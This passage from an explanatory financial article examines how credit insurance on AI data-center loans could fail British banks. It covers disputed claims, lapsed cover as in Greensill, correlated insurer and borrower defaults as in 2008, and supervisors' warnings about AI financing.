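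| Borrower and all four insurers default | $140 million | $38.5 million | $8.5 million | $110 million |
| Borrower and all four insurers default, and the building sells for half as much | $245 million | $67.4 million | $8.5 million | $186.1 million |

In the disputed case, the bank did not tell the insurers that the tenant had asked for a lower rent. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, the consequences depend on what the insurers would have done if they had known. Here they would have charged 2% instead of 1%, so they owe

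share of the claim = premium charged ÷ premium they would have charged = 1% ÷ 2% = 50%.

If the insurers would have refused the business altogether, they could cancel the policy, return the premium and pay nothing. If the bank had deliberately hidden the fact, they could also keep the premium. The example includes $5 million of legal costs but not the bank's cost of funding a disputed payment while it waits. At an interest rate of 5%, that cost is $8.75 million a year on a payment of $175 million.

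The table assumes that insurers that fail still pay 55% of what they owe, in line with the 45% LGD in the UK rules. With an LGD of 22.5%, which Spong reports ITFA wants, the bank's cost in the fourth case would fall from $110 million to $94 million. All four insurers are unlikely to fail together, and if only the largest failed, the bank's cost would be $91 million.

So the dispute costs this bank more than the failure of every insurer on the policy would. The bank is still better off than an uninsured lender in all four defaults, and even in the last one insurance saves it $59 million.

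### When the cover ends before the loan

The policy in the example lasts as long as the loan. If it lasted only three years, the borrower would still owe $350 million when it ended, and the amount the bank had at risk would rise at once from $175 million to $350 million. The bank could look for a new policy, but if the tenant was in trouble by then, insurers might refuse or charge far more. The old insurers would owe nothing, because the borrower had not missed a payment before their policy ended.

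Data center loans can cause this problem even when the policy and the loan end on the same day, because borrowers often repay most of the money at the end. A borrower that could not refinance might ask the bank for two more years. The insurers would have to agree, and would probably want an additional premium. If they refused, the bank could declare a default and make a claim, or extend the loan and carry all the risk itself.

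Greensill Capital, a British and Australian finance company, collapsed within days of losing its credit insurance in March 2021. Greensill paid companies' suppliers early, collected the money from the companies later, and sold the debts to investors, including funds run by Credit Suisse. Those investors relied on the insurance, much of which came through the Bond & Credit Company (BCC), an Australian agency that signed policies for larger insurers. In 2020 BCC said one of its underwriters had exceeded the agreed limits, and told Greensill it would not renew the cover. Greensill asked a court in Sydney to make the insurers extend it, but the judge refused on 1 March 2021, the day the policies ended. Credit Suisse immediately froze about $10 billion of funds, and Greensill entered insolvency proceedings a week later.

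If a policy lapsed, HSBC or Barclays could be left with more data center risk than it had planned for, while other banks were trying to shed theirs. The lapse would not make either bank collapse, because both fund their loans largely with deposits and have not promised depositors that the loans are insured.

### What disputed claims turn on

Greensill's German bank and investors in its debts claimed on the policies, and the insurers denied that they had to pay. The litigation in Australia was largely about what Greensill had disclosed when it bought the cover and whether BCC's underwriter had the authority to sign the policies. The insurers alleged that Greensill had misrepresented or concealed important facts.

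A loan against a data center is easier to document than many of Greensill's assets, some of which depended on sales that its clients had not yet made. The limits of an insurance agent's authority matter more to HSBC and Barclays, because agents like BCC also sell credit insurance to banks. A bank that buys from one should check what the agent is allowed to sign.

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO won a dispute with insurers over the meaning of one clause. It had financed cocoa traders that failed at the end of 2016, and lost money when it sold the cocoa. It claimed about £33 million under a marine cargo policy. The insurers argued that such a policy covered physical loss or damage, not a customer's default. But an unusual clause in the policy protected the bank if a customer did not complete a purchase, and some of the insurers had signed without reading it. The Court of Appeal in London upheld the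 bank's claim in November 2021, almost five years after the traders failed.

Insurers in the London market survey paid most accepted claims on time, so these cases are not typical. But many policies require private arbitration of disputes, so court records don't reliably show how often banks and insurers disagree.

### When the borrower and the insurer fail together

If an insurer fails while the borrower is still paying, the bank can buy another policy. The greater danger is that the insurer and the borrower default in the same year. The earlier estimate of a one in 200,000 chance of this assumed that the two defaults were unrelated.

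Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance each year of a severe AI slump. In a slump the borrower has a 20% chance of default and the insurer 1%. In other years the chances are 0.61% and 0.03%, so the averages are still 1% and 0.05%. The chance that both default in the same year is

2% × 20% × 1% + 98% × 0.61% × 0.03% ≈ 0.0042%,

or about one in 24,000. That is eight times as likely as before. Once the borrower has defaulted, the chance that the insurer defaults in the same year is about one in 240, instead of one in 2,000. If the insurer had so much AI business that it could fail only in a slump, the chance would be one in 100.

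A slump could weaken an insurer in several ways at once. Banks would claim on policies for different data centers, and the AI-related bonds the insurer owns would lose value. Its reinsurers might be paying claims on the same projects for other insurers. The insurer would also write new policies in a worse market, with less capital to support them.

A downgrade of the insurer can cause the bank trouble even if the insurer never fails. A cut from A to BBB would raise the insurer's standardized risk weight from 50% to 75%. In the earlier calculation, cover from an A-rated insurer freed $140 million of capital on $5 billion of strong project loans with a risk weight of 70%. After the downgrade, the cover would free none, and the bank would have to hold that $140 million again just as its borrowers were getting weaker.

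### What happened in 2008

Bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac once had a very safe business guaranteeing the bonds of American states and cities, which rarely defaulted. In the years before the financial crisis, they also guaranteed securities backed by home loans, and banks that held these securities treated the guarantees as protection. Some of these insurers failed or came close to failing in the crisis.

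When house prices fell across the United States, the securities lost value together. The smaller insurer ACA had guaranteed more than $60 billion of debt with less than $500 million of capital, so a loss of under 1% would have wiped out its capital. In December 2007 Standard & Poor's cut ACA's rating from A to CCC in one step. Merrill Lynch wrote down about $3 billion of its hedges with bond insurers that quarter. The insurers that sold Merrill this protection had guaranteed the same kind of assets for their other customers.

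The insurance group AIG had sold credit default swaps on similar securities through its AIG Financial Products unit. These contracts required AIG to hand over cash as the securities fell in price or as its own credit rating fell, even if nobody had yet missed a payment. By mid-September 2008, AIG could not raise enough cash. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and AIG's customers got their money because the government had stepped in.

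### How close is the comparison?

AIG sold many kinds of insurance around the world, but its size and diversification didn't stop one unit from nearly destroying it. The capital and reserve rules for AIG's insurance companies didn't cover that unit's swaps. Today, an insurer that signs a credit policy for a British bank normally has to hold capital against it. How well that capital protects the bank depends on how accurately the insurer estimates a one-in-200-year loss, and there has been no AI slump on which to base the estimate.

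Credit insurance also lacks the collateral calls that ruined AIG. The insurer pays after a missed payment and a waiting period, so a fall in the price of data center debt does not by itself force it to find cash. But this leaves the bank with no collateral to draw on if the insurer fails. A policy that required the insurer to post more collateral in a slump would protect the bank better but make the insurer more likely to run out of money.

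Most multi-line insurers also have far less of their business in credit than the bond insurers did. Credit insurance averaged less than 2% of premiums at the multi-line insurers in an ITFA survey, according to GTR. ITFA was arguing for gentler capital rules, and its figure predates the recent growth in data center cover, but the true share would have to be many times higher for these companies to resemble ACA.

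Suppose an insurer with $2 billion of capital has covered $200 million of data center loans and owns $1 billion of AI-related bonds. If all the loans defaulted and lost 60%, and the bonds fell by 20%, it would lose $120 million on the policies and $200 million on the bonds, or 16% of its capital. It might lose its A rating, but it could still pay the bank, partly because it had limited its cover for data center loans to $200 million. Sector limits like this make cover more reliable, although they also make it harder for Barclays to find.

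Specialist insurers have less other business to help them absorb losses. At Lloyd's of London, a central fund can pay policyholders if the investors behind a syndicate cannot. But those investors can provide part of their capital as letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, so some of the risk could return to the banking system.

Insurers may also end up covering riskier loans. Brokers and insurers told GTR they worried that higher capital requirements would make it uneconomic to insure the safest loans, and that banks would bring them only the riskier ones. Carol Searle, general counsel of the broker Texel, warned that this could shrink the market's capacity in the long run. Riskier loans would also make a crisis hit insurers harder than their past claims suggest.

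### How much comfort is a clean record?

The strongest evidence against a repeat of 2008 is that EU regulators knew of no EU credit insurer that had defaulted. According to ICISA's *EBA publishes report long awaited report on the use of credit insurance*, the UK regulator treated the lack of insolvencies as a lack of evidence. As the argument over the 45% LGD showed, a record without defaults can't be used to measure how much an insurer's customers would lose if it defaulted.

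Even on how often insurers fail, the record says less than it seems to. Suppose regulators had watched 50 credit insurers for 20 years, or 1,000 insurer-years in all, without seeing a default. A common statistical rule puts the highest default rate that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, at about

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% a year.

That is six times the 0.05% in the earlier example. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 6,000 insurer-years of data. The rule also assumes that each insurer-year is a separate test, but all 50 insurers went through the same recessions and received some of the same government support.

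A record limited to EU credit insurers leaves out the American bond insurers and may also leave out general insurers that sell some credit cover. Some of those general insurers have failed, including Britain's Independent Insurance in 2001. Many of the companies that could cover HSBC's and Barclays' loans are general insurers.

### What supervisors have said

In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that if AI companies borrowed more, a fall in their share prices could also mean losses for lenders. The Bank was more concerned by 26 November 2026, when it published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Its Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. It also said that the UK financial system had been resilient and that spillovers between markets had so far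 been limited.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance would more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had similar concerns. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that underlying demand is hard to gauge when financing is circular, for example when a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. That makes it harder for a bank to judge whether a tenant will need its data center in five years. According to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), the ECB also saw greater weaknesses in parts of the non-bank financial sector and warned that prices could fall abruptly if expectations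 about AI changed.

Much of the official work on how banks pass on loan risk concerns synthetic risk transfers (SRTs), not ordinary credit insurance. The ECB's November review included a separate article on SRTs, *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers* (Storz, 2026). Jakubowski reported the ECB's warning that growing reliance on non-bank investors for this protection could expose euro area banks to financial stability risks.

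*Recycling Risk*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025), was somewhat more reassuring. It found that banks had used these deals on more than $1 trillion of assets since 2016, but that stricter rules and the market's small size had contained the risks for now. The researchers were concerned about borrowed money in the system and about rollover risk, the danger that a bank cannot replace a deal when it ends. Insurance has the same problem if the policy ends before the loan does.

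The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also judged the risks modest, but its *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026) cautioned that they could build up undetected because information was limited and fragmented. AIMA, which represents hedge funds and private credit managers, some of which invest in SRTs, said in *BIS calls for enhanced monitoring of SRT market despite ‘modest’ risks* that the market had held up during recent turbulence. But it also listed the paper's concerns, including the links between banks and the investors that protect them.

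Claims Journal's *Insurers Want a Bigger Slice of the Bank Risk Transfer Boom* (2026) reported in August that insurers were seeking a bigger share of SRTs. The law firm Cadwalader notes that the UK regulator accepts unfunded protection in these deals in principle, if the deals meet its conditions. A bank could therefore depend on the same insurer for policies on individual loans and for part of an SRT.

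The International Association of Insurance Supervisors has paid more attention to what insurers own. In 2025 it examined life insurers' growing investments in hard-to-value private assets and their use of reinsurers in other countries. This work is relevant to insurers that own data center debt, but it would not show how much of the same debt they had insured for banks.

### Where the public record runs out

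Outsiders would have trouble tracing the risk because the company behind a project is often not the one that owes the money. International Banker uses Meta's Hyperion campus as an example. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, but a separate company owes the project's debt. A total of Meta's own bonds would omit that debt, even though the project's lenders depend on Meta's rent and guarantee.

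Neither the banks' figures nor the insurers' show which reinsurer would finally pay. The banks' Pillar 3 reports, which regulators require, show how much lending is covered by guarantees and similar promises, but not who the insurers are or how much of the cover is for data centers. European insurers report premiums and claims for "credit and suretyship insurance", a category that combines insurance on bank loans and unpaid invoices with guarantees that builders will finish their work.

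Regulators can see more than the public. In *Synthetic but how much risk transfer*, Osberghaus and Schepens used the ECB's credit registry to study individual SRTs, but the public cannot search the registry, and it does not cover loans made by British banks in the UK. Even official data has gaps, especially on how SRT investors fund themselves, according to AIMA's summary of the BIS paper.

Those gaps matter because a bank can lend to the investor that protects it. If a fund borrows $60 million from a bank toward a $100 million SRT deposit, and defaults on the data center loans use up the whole deposit, the bank gets $100 million but may not get its $60 million back. If the fund borrows from a different bank, the loss moves to that bank and stays in the banking system.

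It is not publicly known which insurers Barclays and HSBC would use, what share of each loan the policies would cover, how long the policies would last, or who the data centers' tenants are. Even if Barclays insured $5 billion of data center risk, its next Pillar 3 report might show only a larger total for guaranteed loans.
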